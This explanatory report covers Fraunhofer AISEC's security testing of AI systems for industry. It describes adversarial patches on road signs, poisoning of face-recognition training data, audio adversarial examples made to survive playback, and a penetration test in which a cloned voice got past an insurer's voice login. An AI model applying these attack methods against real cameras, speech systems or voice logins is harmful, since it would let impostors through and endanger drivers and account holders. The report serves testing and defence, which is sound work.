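# Fraunhofer AISEC's security testing of AI systems for industry

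## What Fraunhofer AISEC is and what companies can order

The Fraunhofer Institute for Applied and Integrated Security (AISEC) is a German public cybersecurity research institute in Garching, near Munich. It belongs to the Fraunhofer-Gesellschaft, a nonprofit organisation for applied research that does much of its work under contract. One of AISEC's seven research departments, Cognitive Security Technologies (CST), works on artificial intelligence. Its researchers attack machine learning systems to learn how they fail and help the owners make them harder to fool. They also build AI tools that protect other computer systems. A company that sells face recognition cameras or runs a voice login can hire them to test its system.

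According to Fraunhofer AISEC, the computer scientist Claudia Eckert founded it in 2009 as a project group within another Fraunhofer institute, and it became a separate institute in December 2013. Its *Jahresbericht 2024* (annual report) lists 166 employees and 66 student assistants for 2024. A June 2026 leaflet (Fraunhofer AISEC, 2026) gives 230 employees, and the institute's website now gives "around 260". The two 2024 figures add up to 232, so the leaflet probably counts the students as employees. The website's figure may not, so it can't be compared directly with the leaflet's. AISEC does not give a separate figure for CST.

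Franziska Boenisch became director of Fraunhofer AISEC on 1 October 2026, and Georg Sigl, a director since 2010, took over as managing director, according to the institute's *Press Releases* page. Boenisch specialises in the security and privacy of machine learning. She came from CISPA, a German research centre for information security, where she co-led a laboratory on the subject, and she had been a doctoral researcher at AISEC from 2019 to 2022. The 2024 report lists Philip Sperl and Gerhard Wunder as heads of CST, and Sperl (2025) still signs as head of department in *AI and Security*, an April 2025 slide deck. AISEC announced no change at CST in its press releases from June to October 2026, so Sperl and Wunder are the latest heads on record.

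### How an attacker gets at a model

A machine learning model is a program that learns its behaviour from examples instead of following hand-written rules. An attacker can target it through its inputs, its training data or its outputs. For example, an attacker could use all three against a camera system that opens an office door for employees.

An outsider could get through the door by wearing glasses with a printed pattern, computed so that the model matches their face to an employee's. Researchers call an input deliberately altered in this way an adversarial example. In data poisoning, a helper with access to the photo collection files the outsider's pictures under an employee's name before training, so the finished model opens the door without a disguise. An outsider can also use the model's outputs to extract information. By submitting many photos and recording the match score for each,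 they can work out whether a certain person was in the training data, or even roughly what an employee's face looks like. Müller (2023), in *IT-Sicherheit und künstliche Intelligenz*, a CST presentation for industry, gives medical and financial records as examples of what attackers can extract from neural networks.

An ordinary software flaw can be traced to a specific place in the code. If a programmer forgets to limit the length of a password field, an attacker can enter enough text to overwrite memory, but a few lines of code fix the flaw, and other programmers can check that the fix works. In the door camera, every line of code may do exactly what its author intended. The weakness is in the model's learned numbers, often millions of them, and nobody can identify which ones to correct. Retraining the model against one printed pattern helps against that pattern and similar ones, but it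 often makes the model somewhat less accurate on ordinary faces, and a different pattern may still get through.

For this reason, testers in the field mostly report rates, usually robust accuracy, which is the share of test inputs that a model still gets right under a stated attack. The number means little without a threat model, which is a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can do. For example, an attacker with a copy of the door camera's model can compute the best pattern away from the camera, while one who can only stand in front of the lens has to experiment and will usually do worse.

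### The five evaluation offers

Fraunhofer AISEC's *Cognitive Security Technologies* page lists the department's services under the headings "Evaluate Security", "Design Security" and "Maintain Security". The evaluation heading has five entries, most of them a single line. AISEC does not specify what a client must provide or what form the results take, so the account below bases those details on general practice in the research field.

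Among AI-based security products, AISEC names face recognition cameras and audio systems, the latter covering speech synthesis, voice recognition and voice-based user recognition. A client would normally supply the device or access to the running service and, for a deeper test, the model file. Testers check whether somebody can get past the product by passing for another person or by going unrecognised. If they have only the device, they learn what a capable stranger could do. The model file lets them come much closer to the worst case, but a poor result is then weaker evidence of the risk from passers-by. Speech synthesis is an odd item in this list because it doesn't protect anything, and AISEC does not explain why it is included. One sensible test would be whether the synthesiser's output gets past a voice login.

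For an **explainability** analysis, the client provides a model and a set of typical inputs to learn which parts of an input drove the decision. In a security test, this mainly helps catch shortcuts, which are accidental features of a dataset that let a model score well without learning the task. For example, if an explanation method highlights the wallpaper behind an employee's head, the door camera's model may be relying on the background, a problem its accuracy figure won't reveal. Explanation methods can also be wrong, so a highlighted region is better treated as a lead than as a finding.

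**Hardware testing with AI.** AISEC describes this as reverse engineering and penetration testing of hardware, and gives side-channel attacks on embedded devices as the example. In a side-channel attack, the tester measures a physical effect of a chip's computation, such as its power consumption, and infers the secret key from it. An AI model learns how the measurements relate to the key by training on a device whose key is known. The client hands over sample devices and learns whether an attacker with physical access could extract the key. This service tests the chip, which need not run any AI, so it does not suit a company that wants its own model examined.

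**Datasets.** The department checks training data for random errors, such as wrong annotations, and for deliberate poisoning. The client would supply the data with its labels and preferably a record of where each part came from. The two problems need different searches because random labelling mistakes tend to stand out from neighbouring examples, while a competent poisoner picks examples that don't. This is also the offer with the clearest evidence of a paying customer. According to Fraunhofer AISEC's *Jahresbericht 2023*, CST worked that year on the integrity of AI datasets for Bundesdruckerei, the federal printing and identity company, and for a firm called Logsight. The team developed concepts for maintaining, analysing and cleaning data, which is somewhat broader than inspecting one finished dataset.

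In a review of a **training pipeline**, the department checks whether the preprocessing, algorithms and metrics are correct. The client hands over the code, the settings and the split between training and test data, and learns whether the reported performance figures measure what they are supposed to. Many of the faults are mundane. If one payment in a hundred is fraudulent, a detector that never raises an alarm is 99% accurate. If photos of the same person appear in both the training and test sets, the test measures memorization instead of performance on new people. Neither fault involves an attacker, but either would make a robustness figure based on that pipeline meaningless.

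These five entries do not include attacks through the outputs, but Müller's presentation does. In it, CST also offers to uncover privacy leaks in AI systems, remove personal data from a trained model and train with differential privacy, which limits how much any single record can influence the result. A client worried about leaks could therefore ask about the test, even though the website does not list it.

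The evaluation list also omits chatbots and AI agents, a larger gap for a buyer in late 2026. It includes cameras and audio systems but no language models. The department does work on language models. Fraunhofer AISEC's *Annual Report 2025* has a CST chapter on designing generative AI securely, and AISEC is a partner in MÖVE, a Bundesdruckerei-led comparison of AI models for public authorities. Both suggest expertise, but neither is a standard test that a company can order for its own chatbot.

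### Offers that use AI to protect something else

Bitkom's *Leitfaden KI & Informationssicherheit* (2025), a guide from the German digital industry association, treats the security of AI and the use of AI for IT security as separate subjects. CST does both and mixes them in its list of services. Most entries under "Design Security" and "Maintain Security" concern the use of AI for IT security. The department builds prototypes that spot anomalies or fraud, applies language processing to security log files, automates parts of data protection compliance and develops detectors for deepfakes. In all of these, AI is used to protect a network, a payment system or a newsroom.

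The main exception is privacy-preserving machine learning, under "Design Security". The department helps a client train a model on someone else's data while keeping the data or the model confidential. This protects a machine learning system, but it is development work and does not test an existing product.

### Training courses

Companies can also order staff training from AISEC, which teaches through the Lernlabor Cybersicherheit, a network of eight Fraunhofer institutes and ten universities of applied sciences. In the 2024 report, the institute presents a course by Nicolas Müller, a CST researcher, on making machine learning models more resistant to attacks, manipulation and data leaks. It gives the example of a bank that wants its model to keep recognising suspicious transactions when fraudsters try to evade it. AISEC also tailors courses and teaches them on clients' premises. The institute's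 own project manager for the Lernlabor, Vivija Čeprkalo-Simić, claims that training of this depth exists nowhere else.

Müller's teaching page lists two recurring courses for industry at the Fraunhofer Academy, "Cognitive Cyber Security" (since 2018) and "Machine Learning for IT-Security" (since 2019). Their titles suggest that they lean towards using AI for defence, so someone who has to secure a model may want to check the syllabus before booking.

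### What a client gets for the money

AISEC offers standard Fraunhofer contracts for all of this work, and its *Opportunities for collaboration* page lists options including security tests, feasibility studies and publicly funded joint projects. The institute does not publish prices, a sample report from an AI test or the number of its clients. The two customers it interviews in the 2024 report, Governikus and the sensor maker SICK, discuss usable security, cryptography and risk assessment rather than AI testing. In Fraunhofer AISEC's *1. Cybersicherheitstag* (2023) slides, "AI and security" accounts for 9% of that year's industry revenue, which gives a rough idea of scale. AISEC calls itself "a national leader" in hardening and robustness analysis, citing its publications and industrial partners but offering no comparison with others.

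CST is developing a testing procedure that yields performance indicators, so that owners can estimate how vulnerable their model is, much as they would after a conventional penetration test. AISEC presents this as a research area, so a client should ask how much of it is ready for use. In general, such indicators cover only the attacks that were tried, but they are useful for comparing two versions of a model under the same attack, deciding whether hardening is worthwhile, and holding a supplier to a promise.

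A test report can also serve as evidence under the EU AI Act, the EU's 2024 regulation on AI. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and to maintain it throughout their life. The threats it lists for providers to address, where appropriate, include data poisoning, adversarial examples and attacks on confidentiality. It does not set a minimum robust accuracy or prescribe a particular test.

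The article does not cover every product CST might test. The Act's high-risk list includes systems that identify people remotely by their biometric features, such as a camera that identifies faces in a crowd. It exempts systems that only confirm a claimed identity, such as an ordinary voice login. Cars come under separate vehicle legislation.

The 2024 text set a start date of 2 August 2026 for systems on the high-risk list and 2 August 2027 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest, largely because the technical standards were late. Many older guides still give the original dates, so providers should take their deadline from the current consolidated text.

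A provider that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to meet the corresponding requirement. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC took on the drafting, and their draft on AI cybersecurity is numbered prEN 18282. A finished standard creates this presumption only once the Commission has cited it in the EU's Official Journal. A provider of biometric systems that cannot rely on harmonised standards, or does not apply them in full, needs an assessment by a notified body, an outside organisation that a member state has designated for the purpose.

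AISEC does not present itself as such a body for AI, and it advertises no certificate for a client's AI system. In his presentation, Müller describes measuring robustness as a "basis for certification", which leaves the certifying to someone else. The institute's own certificates do not cover the testing of AI models. Its *Quality Management* page lists ISO 9001 for its management and, since 2024, the highest assurance level of the Common Criteria, an international IT security standard, for its hardware laboratory.

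Companies that need a certificate can go to other organisations in Germany. TÜV SÜD, a commercial testing company in Munich, audits organisations against ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI. The certificate covers how a company runs its AI, not whether a particular model withstands an attack. TÜViT, the IT security company of the TÜV NORD group, evaluates products under the Common Criteria. Two other Fraunhofer institutes do research that overlaps with AISEC's. Fraunhofer IAIS near Bonn published a catalogue for assessing AI in 2021 that covers fairness, transparency and data protection as well as security. Fraunhofer IKS in Munich concentrates on safety, meaning that an AI system in a car or a machine does no harm even when nobody is attacking it. A camera maker that needs a certificate for a tender would start with one of the TÜV companies, but CST is the closer match if it wants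 to know whether someone wearing printed glasses can get the door to open.

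## How image models for vehicles and factories are tested

The testing procedure that CST is developing starts with performance indicators. Fraunhofer AISEC then hardens the model based on the results. In the research field, a full test has six steps: the tester and the client agree on the scope, write a threat model, choose the attacks, measure the results, harden the model and test it again.

AISEC documents only the measurement and hardening steps, and it doesn't name the indicators it uses. The description of the other steps below is based on general practice. Müller's slides show both ordinary attacks and attacks "over the air", which reach the model through a sensor such as a camera, so the department evidently knows both kinds. AISEC names autonomous driving as a field where adversarial examples are a danger, but its list of services mentions neither cars nor factory inspection cameras.

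### Scope and threat model

The scope determines how much of the product the tester attacks. For a car's sign recognition, this could be the model file alone, the model with its camera, or the whole car up to the brakes. If the car also has a map that marks a stop sign, it may brake even when the model misreads the sign. Testing the model alone can therefore overstate the danger, but it makes the source of a failure much easier to find.

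The threat model has to state what the attacker may change, and researchers usually express this as a bound. Let x be an image, y its correct label and f the model. The loss L is a number that grows as the model's output moves away from y. The attacker looks for a change δ to the image that solves this problem:

maximise L(f(x + δ), y), subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here ε is the largest change the threat model allows. A common choice for photos is 8/255, which means no colour value may move by more than 8 of its 255 steps, a change people hardly notice. *DLA* (Sperl, Kao and colleagues, 2019), a paper from the department, uses a definition of success that is common in the field and stricter than a higher loss. Under this definition, an attack succeeds when the model classifies x correctly and x + δ wrongly, while a person would give both images the same label.

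When testing an attack that uses a sticker on a stop sign, known as an adversarial patch, testers limit the sticker's size and position. They don't limit how much it changes the colour of each pixel, because an attacker can print it in any colour.

The threat model also specifies how much access the attacker has to the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's architecture and learned parameters and can calculate how each pixel affects the loss. In a black-box attack, the attacker has neither, but can train a separate model, compute adversarial examples for it and try them on the target, which often works. The review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) distinguishes digital attacks, in which the attacker supplies image files directly to the model, from physical attacks, in which the attacker alters an object and a camera photographs it.

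Realistic attacks on a car's camera are physical, since a stranger can put a sticker on a road sign but can't normally reach the image stream inside the car. It is still sensible to assume white-box access, meaning full knowledge of the model, because manufacturers put the same model in thousands of cars and an attacker can buy one and take it apart. *Evaluating Automated Driving Planner Robustness against Adversarial Influence* (Molina-Markham, Ionescu and colleagues, 2022), a paper from the US research organisation MITRE, assumes that the attacker cannot get into the vehicle's systems but knows the object detector in full, because it is easy to obtain. A black-box test through the car's own camera is closer to what a passer-by could do, but if the model passes, that may only mean that the tester ran out of time. Digital tests remain useful for comparing versions of a model, because a tester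 can run thousands of images overnight and repeat the test exactly.

Few strangers get near an inspection camera that sorts out cracked parts, so an attacker is more likely to be an employee or a supplier who wants defective parts to pass. An employee may be able to copy the model file, so a white-box test makes sense. A supplier learns only which parts come back, so a black-box test with few attempts is more realistic. Physical attacks are easier to engineer than on a road because the camera hangs at a fixed height under constant light. A digital attack is possible if somebody can reach the network between the camera and the computer. But that person could just as easily send an old photo of a good part, which hardening the model would not prevent, so the factory should secure that connection first.

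### Choosing the attacks

Adversarial images can lose their effect when printed. Alexey Kurakin, Ian Goodfellow and Samy Bengio printed and photographed adversarial images for *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016), some of which still fooled the model. Images from a one-step attack kept their effect better than those from attacks that refine the change over many small steps, possibly because the subtler patterns get lost in the photo. The attack that works best on image files is therefore not always the best one for a street sign.

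A common remedy is called Expectation over Transformation. Sava (2021), in *Robust Physical Attacks on Neural Networks*, a bachelor's thesis written in cooperation with AISEC, describes it as translating physical transformations into mathematical functions. The attacker optimises the pattern over many simulated views of the scene, for example turned, darker or further away. If t stands for one such view, the problem becomes:

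maximise the average over t of L(f(t(x + δ)), y)

The result depends on which views the attacker simulates. *On the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) reports that adversarial examples computed for one set of transformations do not always work under another. Sava, Schulze and colleagues in the department followed the thesis with *Assessing the Impact of Transformations on Physical Adversarial Attacks* (2022). They offer their findings to people who generate such attacks and to researchers studying the weaknesses of defences.

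Changes in an adversarial patch's size and rotation have much the same effect on screen and in print, but colour changes are hard to match because printers and lamps shift them. If a tester leaves out a colour shift that occurs on the road, the patch fails there and the model seems more robust than it is.

Vehicles often have more than one camera, so a pattern may have to work from several angles at once. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Multi-Camera Systems* (Răduţoiu, Schulze and colleagues, 2023) extended physical attacks to this case. Two of its four authors worked at AISEC.

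The tester also needs the client's own model. *CATI*, an open-source framework for testing attacks on vehicle cameras, includes two versions of the object detector YOLO that its developers trained for driving. Several attacks that fool the commonly available versions failed on these two. Testers therefore learn little about a client's product by attacking a stock model. The driving versions are still vulnerable, however, because an attacker who obtains one can compute a new pattern for it.

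*Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Classifiers beyond Standard Baselines* (2024) reports that few realistic white-box attacks target traffic sign classifiers, so testers may have to adapt attacks from other tasks.

Trials with printed patches on real roads are expensive, so researchers run few of them. The benchmark *REAP* (2023) instead combines real street photos with simulated patches. The photos contain more than 14,000 traffic signs, and a program adds a patch to each sign, matching its perspective and lighting.

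### Measuring the result

In an invented example, a client's model gets 950 of 1,000 sign images right, and under attack it still gets 400 of these right. Its robust accuracy is 400 out of 1,000, or 40%. The attack success rate counts only images that the model got right without an attack, so it is 550 out of 950, or 58%. Subtracting robust accuracy from 100% gives 60%, but this includes 50 images that the model got wrong without any attack. A client should check which figure a supplier quotes.

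With 1,000 images, a measured rate of 40% has a sampling error of about 3 percentage points in either direction (1.96 × √(0.4 × 0.6 / 1,000)). Another sample of the same size could easily give 38% or 42%. The formula applies only if the images are independent, so it does not apply to a thousand video frames of the same ten signs.

Suppose the tester had run only a quick one-step attack, and the model had still classified 700 images correctly. The tester would then report a robust accuracy of 70% for the same model, with about the same margin of error, because that margin accounts for the choice of images but not the choice of attack. Measured robust accuracy is an upper limit on what the model would achieve against the best possible attacker. Careful testers therefore run several attacks and count an image as correct only if the model withstands all of them.

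Fixed tests can also make a system look better than it is. Fernández Llorca, Hamon and colleagues (2024), in *Testing autonomous vehicles and AI*, warn that a manufacturer could tune a car to react to the standard dummies on a test track but not to pedestrians who look different. For attacks, Molina-Markham and colleagues claim that the tester has to try to defeat the specific protection being tested.

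The researchers compared a protection that cross-checks two object detectors, GPS and a map with a dummy protection that never raises an alarm. Both got similar scores on some of the manipulated stop signs, so a test set of only those signs would have rated the dummy about as highly as the real protection. The researchers therefore let a search program vary the strength of the printed pattern, the sign's height and its three angles. In 150 attempts, each taking about an hour of computing, the program found no sign that defeated the real protection. Unlike robust accuracy, this result gives the client a rough idea of how much effort an attack would take. The team also tried three of the patterns on a real vehicle in a parking lot. The scores differed from the simulated ones but came out in the same order, which is encouraging, though three patterns are a small sample.

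### Hardening and retesting

Developers often begin with adversarial training, in which they add adversarial examples with the correct labels to the training data. Sperl and colleagues recommend it as a first defence, but not as the only one. Compressing or smoothing every image before classification destroys some attack patterns but also removes detail from ordinary images and lowers accuracy on them.

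For the retest, testers need to compute new attacks against the hardened model. In the invented example, the model might now get 800 of the old attacked images right but only 600 of the new ones, and 930 of the clean images instead of 950. Hardening would then have raised robust accuracy from 40% to 60%, not to the 80% measured with the old attacks, and lowered accuracy on ordinary signs by 2 percentage points. Testers should also repeat the black-box attacks, because some defences only hide the information that white-box attacks use for their calculations. If a black-box attack does better than a white-box attack, even though the white-box attacker knows more about the model, the white-box attack has probably failed for technical reasons.

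The same rule applies to detectors, which leave the model unchanged and raise an alarm when an input looks like an attack. An attacker who knows about the detector can try to fool it and the model at the same time. On this point, *On the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models to Adversarial Attacks* cites Kerckhoffs's principle from cryptography, which holds that a system should stay secure even if the attacker knows how it works.

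The department's best-documented defence, DLA (Dense-Layer-Analysis), detects adversarial examples. Sperl and colleagues suspected that these leave a recognisable trace in a network's dense layers, where each neuron is connected to every neuron in the previous layer. They computed adversarial examples with five attack methods, recorded the neurons' activity for clean and attacked images, and trained a second network to tell the two apart. When the second network flags an input, a human expert examines it.

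The researchers tested the detector mainly on MNIST, which contains small images of handwritten digits, and CIFAR10, which contains colour photos of 32 by 32 pixels. The F1 score in the table combines the share of attacks the detector catches with the share of its alarms that are real attacks. A perfect score is 1.

| Result | MNIST | CIFAR10 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| F1 score on the attack used in training | 0.975 to 0.993 | 0.727 to 0.855 |
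| Clean images that set off an alarm (mean) | 2% | 22% |
| Attacks missed (mean) | 1% | 16% |
| Success of attacks adapted to the detector | 99% | 84.1% |

The digits are an easy case, and the photos are closer to what a factory or a car would need. At the CIFAR10 rate, a factory that photographs 1,000 parts an hour would send about 220 of them to the human expert even without an attack.

Sperl and colleagues also expected the method to catch future, unknown attacks. Alarm networks recognised several attacks that were not in their training data, but not the strongest attack in the study, which Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner had developed. Averaged over the alarm networks, the F1 score for this attack on CIFAR10 was only about 0.50. A detector that always raised the alarm would score 0.67 on equal numbers of clean and attacked images. These results only weakly support the claim about future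 attacks, because a serious attacker would start with the strongest method.

The team also tested attackers who know about the detector. Carlini and Wagner had bypassed earlier detectors in 100% of cases, and adapted attacks on DLA succeeded almost as often on MNIST's handwritten digits. Sperl and colleagues argue that DLA still forces the attacker to change the image more. On MNIST the average change grew by 62%, compared with about 10% for earlier detectors. On CIFAR10 it grew from 0.14 to 5.06. If colour values run from 0 to 1, the typical change per value rose from a quarter of a percent of the full range to about 9%, which a person would probably notice. That helps only where a person looks at the images, which nobody does in a moving car, and a sticker on a sign doesn't have to be invisible.

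The department has a different defence against patches. *Near Real-time Detection and Rectification of Adversarial Patches* (Kao, Ghanmi and colleagues, 2024) describes a program that finds the affected region, restores it and passes the repaired image to the model. The team compared several restoration methods and reports that the process takes considerably less time than an average person needs to recognise a traffic sign and decide whether to brake. That is a reasonable minimum speed for a car. It doesn't show whether a patch designed to escape the detector would get through, and a client interested in this defence should ask for that test.

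Newer work sets a higher standard. *Saliuitl* (2025) criticises earlier defences because their developers did not adapt them to several patches in one image, or did not test this case, although an attacker can use more than one. *DisPatch* (2025) redraws the whole picture with an image generator, then replaces suspicious regions with the redrawn version. It says an ideal defence must be robust against adapted attacks. *AntiStyler*, from the 2026 computer vision conference CVPR, masks pixels that have the "random" look typical of patches. It aims to avoid the slow processing of earlier methods and their loss of accuracy on clean images. An informed attacker would respond with a patch that looks like an ordinary picture. Such patches exist, and *Revisiting Adversarial Patch* (2025) includes a defence built against them in its comparison. Its dataset has 94 types of patches from 13 attack methods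 and 11 object detectors, so a client can now reasonably expect more than a demonstration with one or two stickers.

### The Automotive Security Lab and the driverless truck

AISEC also has an Automotive Security Lab, which analyses the security of complete vehicles and their components and develops and tests protective measures. It holds a certificate at level 3 of TISAX, the car industry's scheme for information security. In its June 2026 leaflet, AISEC does not mention testing AI models at the lab. The contents page of AISEC's 2025 annual report lists the driverless truck project under "Automotive Security", separately from Cognitive Security Technologies.

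The ATLAS-L4 project developed a truck that drives itself on motorways between logistics centres. According to Fraunhofer AISEC's press release *Goal achieved*, twelve partners including the truck maker MAN took part, and a safety driver was on board for every test drive. AISEC analysed the cybersecurity risks of the vehicle and of the control centre that supervises it.

A risk analysis examines possible attacks without carrying them out. For *Cybersecurity risk analysis of an automated driving system*, Wagner, Puch and Emeis (2023) modelled the system from interviews with experts at a truck manufacturer. They found more than 200 threat scenarios, each combining a way into the system with an attack on one of its parts, and 65 significant risks without countermeasures. The joint final report by Anderle, Lippert and colleagues (2025), *Gemeinsamer Schlussbericht*, gives 216 threat scenarios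 and 18 kinds of damage, from leaked video to dangerous driving manoeuvres. With 20 protective measures and a set of assumptions about the design, one significant risk remained: a software flaw in the component that communicates with the outside world. The team judged this risk acceptable after further hardening.

The threat analysis covered perception as one of seven components, but this is different from testing the perception model on altered road signs. The joint report treats machine learning mainly as a legal question. AISEC examined what the EU AI Act would require of such a truck, and its recommendations include additional tests and possible changes to how the partners train and evaluate their models. Fraunhofer AISEC's summary of its own final report lists code analysis and security tests of charging communication and vehicle diagnostics. The Fraunhofer AISEC newsletter *Innovating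 with Security* (2025) describes the institute's contribution as cybersecurity analyses and protection concepts. None of these summaries reports an attack on the driving models, so a vehicle maker who wants its camera model tested should ask for that explicitly.

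## How speech systems, deepfake detectors and training data are tested

Companies may bring three kinds of voice product to a tester. A speech recogniser turns speech into text and fails when it gets the words wrong. A voice login compares a caller's voice with a stored one and fails when it accepts an impostor or rejects the real customer. A deepfake detector checks whether a machine produced the speech, regardless of whose voice it resembles, and fails when it misses a fake or flags a real recording. The measures described here are general practice, while most of the experiments come from the department's own papers.

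### Speech recognition

The usual measure is the word error rate. Testers compare the transcript with what the speaker said and count the words the system substituted (S), deleted (D) and inserted (I). They divide the total by the number of words spoken (N):

word error rate = (S + D + I) / N

Suppose someone says "please lock the front door" and the system writes "please unlock front door now". That is one substitution, one deletion and one insertion in five words, a word error rate of 60%. The measure weights all words equally, so writing "unlock" for "lock" counts the same as writing "a" for "the". Security testers therefore also count how often the system writes the exact phrase an attacker wanted. For near misses, they can use the edit distance, the number of character insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn the transcript into that phrase.

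An attacker can add noise to a recording so that people hear one sentence and a speech recognition system transcribes another. This works well when the attacker feeds the file directly into the system, but the noise often loses its effect when the recording is played through a loudspeaker and picked up by a microphone. *Towards Resistant Audio Adversarial Examples* (Dörr, Markert and colleagues, 2020) addresses one cause of this problem. "Resistant" refers to attack audio that still works after being played aloud, so the method strengthens attacks rather than protecting speech recognition systems from them.

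Fraunhofer AISEC researchers attacked DeepSpeech, an open-source recogniser that cuts audio into 50 slices per second, or one every 320 samples at 16,000 samples per second. An existing attack by Carlini and Wagner adds noise to make the recogniser transcribe a phrase the attacker chose, but the noise fits only one exact slicing. When the researchers put less than 0.05 seconds of silence in front of the file, the transcript differed from the attacker's phrase by up to 30 characters. An attacker in a real room can't avoid such shifts, because moving the loudspeaker by 2.1 cm delays the sound by one sample.

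The team's remedy resembles the simulated views used for printed patches. At each step, they draw a random number R between 1 and 320, add 320 − R samples of silence before the recording and R samples after it, then adjust the noise. After 1,000 steps, they have covered about 306 of the 320 possible shifts. When they fed the four new files directly into DeepSpeech, it transcribed three as the attacker's phrase at every shift, and its transcript of the fourth was at most one character off.

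The results were much weaker when the audio was played through the air. The researchers played each file twenty times, 10 cm from a microphone in a furnished home. The average edit distance fell from 28.0 to 17.6 for one phrase, but only from 19.2 to 18.9 for another. The phrases had 22 to 51 characters, so DeepSpeech's transcripts were still far from what the attacker wanted. Its transcripts of unaltered recordings in the same room were also wrong by 15 to 24 characters on average, so the recogniser itself probably caused some of the failure. The method removes one obstacle for attackers, but the test used only four phrases at 10 cm and did not demonstrate a working attack on a voice assistant.

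Most research on adversarial attacks on speech recognition uses English. Markert, Mirdita and Böttinger (2022), in *Language Dependencies in Adversarial Attacks on Speech Recognition Systems*, compared an English and a German version of DeepSpeech. In each of four experiments they tried 40 attacks per language, such as replacing a sentence, shortening it or inserting a "not". Between 95% and 100% of the attacks succeeded in both languages, so the paper compares how much effort they took. The Carlini and Wagner attack fooled the German version in fewer steps and mostly with quieter noise. With a second attack, which also hides the noise from human listeners, neither version was consistently weaker, and hiding the noise often took more tuning in German.

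The experiment can't separate the effect of language from that of training data, so it doesn't show that German itself is easier to attack. The English recogniser was trained on 1,000 hours of speech and had a word error rate of 8.26%. The German one was trained on 162 hours, and its recipe had given an error rate of 15.1% in earlier work. Whatever the cause, for a German client, a test of a supplier's English recogniser may understate how quickly an attacker could fool the German one, which is a different model and usually has less training data.

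DeepSpeech is also old. *Watch What You Pretrain For* (2022) covers newer recognisers of the Wav2Vec2 type and reports that attacks succeeded 8 to 17% more often when a language model corrected the transcript. The attacker's phrase is normal English too, so the language model corrects the remaining mistakes in it. Tests for clients should therefore cover the complete product, including any correction step.

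### Voice login

A voice login scores how closely each caller matches the stored voice, and the operator sets the minimum score for acceptance. A higher threshold keeps out more impostors but also rejects more customers. The equal error rate (EER) is the error rate at the threshold where the system accepts impostors at the same rate as it rejects customers. It is a quick way to compare systems, since a perfect system has an EER of 0% and one that guesses has an EER of 50%.

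An EER measured with human impostors is weak evidence of how well a voice login rejects cloned voices. A tester would normally report separately how often the login accepts other people, recordings of the customer and synthetic copies of the customer's voice. The threat model specifies how much of the customer's speech is available to the attacker.

According to Fraunhofer AISEC's *Deepfakes* page, its researchers got past the voice login of a major German insurance company in a penetration test. They trained a speech generator on a ten-minute recording of a public speech by the target person, and the fake voice gave them access to that person's account. Similar recordings exist for many managers and politicians. This is the most concrete account the institute has published of an AI test on the kind of system its clients use. AISEC doesn't say when the test took place or whether the insurer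 has since fixed the weakness. It also doesn't give the number of attempts, so the success rate is unknown.

If an insurer responds by adding a deepfake detector to its phone line, the test calls should also go through a phone line. In *On Deepfake Voice Detection*, Delgado, Ramondetti and colleagues (2025) attribute detectors' poor performance in real use mainly to datasets of raw deepfake files, which differ from deepfakes that have passed through a channel such as a phone call.

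### Deepfake detection

Even a detector with a respectable EER can raise mostly false alarms, because fakes are rare. For example, a hypothetical detector that misses 5% of fakes and flags 5% of genuine calls might screen a million calls, of which 1,000 are fake. It would catch 950 fakes but also flag 49,950 genuine calls, so only about 2% of its 50,900 alarms would be right.

The operator could choose a stricter threshold. If the false alarm rate fell to 0.1% and the detector still caught 600 fakes, there would be 999 false alarms and about 38% of alarms would be right, but the detector would miss 400 fakes. A client can't tell from the EER whether a detector can do this, so it should ask what share of fakes the detector catches at a false alarm rate the call centre can handle.

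All of this assumes that the 5% holds outside the laboratory, and AISEC's researchers have spent years showing that such figures often don't. In *Speech is Silver, Silence is Golden*, Müller, Dieckmann and colleagues (2021) examined ASVspoof 2019, the best-known dataset for training and comparing detectors. Genuine recordings in it tend to begin and end with longer silences than the fakes, because speech generators usually produce none. A small neural network given only the length of the silence at the start of each recording reached an EER of 15.1%.

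The researchers then trimmed the silence. The error rate of RawNet2, an established detector, rose from 3.6% to 15.5% when they trained it on trimmed recordings. Another model, trained on untrimmed data, went from about 7% to 35% when they trimmed only the test recordings. Part of the increase arises because trimming also removes legitimate evidence: real silence contains faint background noise that a generator may imitate badly. But that can't explain the result of the one-number network, which received only the length of the silence, so its result is better evidence of a shortcut.

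A year later, in *Does Audio Deepfake Detection Generalize?* (2022), Müller, Czempin and colleagues rebuilt twelve detector designs, trained them on ASVspoof 2019 and tested them on recordings from the internet. Their new test set, In-the-Wild, has 17.2 hours of fake and 20.7 hours of genuine speech from 58 celebrities and politicians. The fakes come from clips advertised as deepfakes, such as Donald Trump reading *Star Wars*, so the labels are trustworthy.

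The team puts the rise in error at about 200 to 1,000 percent, but for the detector that did best on ASVspoof, error rose thirtyfold, from 1.2% to 37%. The lowest EER of any configuration on In-the-Wild was 33.9%, and many did no better than guessing. When the researchers retrained the best configuration on all of ASVspoof 2019, including the test portion, its EER was still 33.1%. The extra data didn't help, probably because all of ASVspoof 2019 derives from one collection of studio recordings.

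The department created MLAAD, a dataset of synthetic speech, to supply more varied data. Müller, Kawa and colleagues (*MLAAD*, 2024) start from M-AILABS, a collection of genuine speech in eight languages, including German. For each pairing of a language and a speech generator, they take 1,000 recordings, translate their text if necessary and have the generator speak it. The first version, from January 2024, had 21 generators, 22 languages and 63 hours of speech. Version 11, from September 2026, has 205 generators, 54 languages and 1,153.6 hours.

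The evidence that MLAAD improves detectors comes from version 1, and most of the dataset's content was added later. The team trained three detectors on each of four datasets and tested them on eight. MLAAD and ASVspoof 2019 were each the best training data for four of the eight, so they complement each other. The researchers expect later versions to do much better but have not rerun the comparison. Detectors could also learn a new shortcut. The genuine speech covers only eight languages, so a detector carelessly trained on all the data could treat every other language as fake.

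In Fraunhofer AISEC's *How to build suitable datasets for successful detection of audio deepfakes*, Müller warns that a detector trained only on English cannot reliably detect fakes in other languages. Testers can check this with MLAAD. *Segmented vs. Contextual Phoneme Encoding for Cross-Language Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026), for example, trains on German, English and Spanish and tests on French, Italian, Polish, Russian and Ukrainian. A German client could instead ask for a test in which German is among the languages left out of training.

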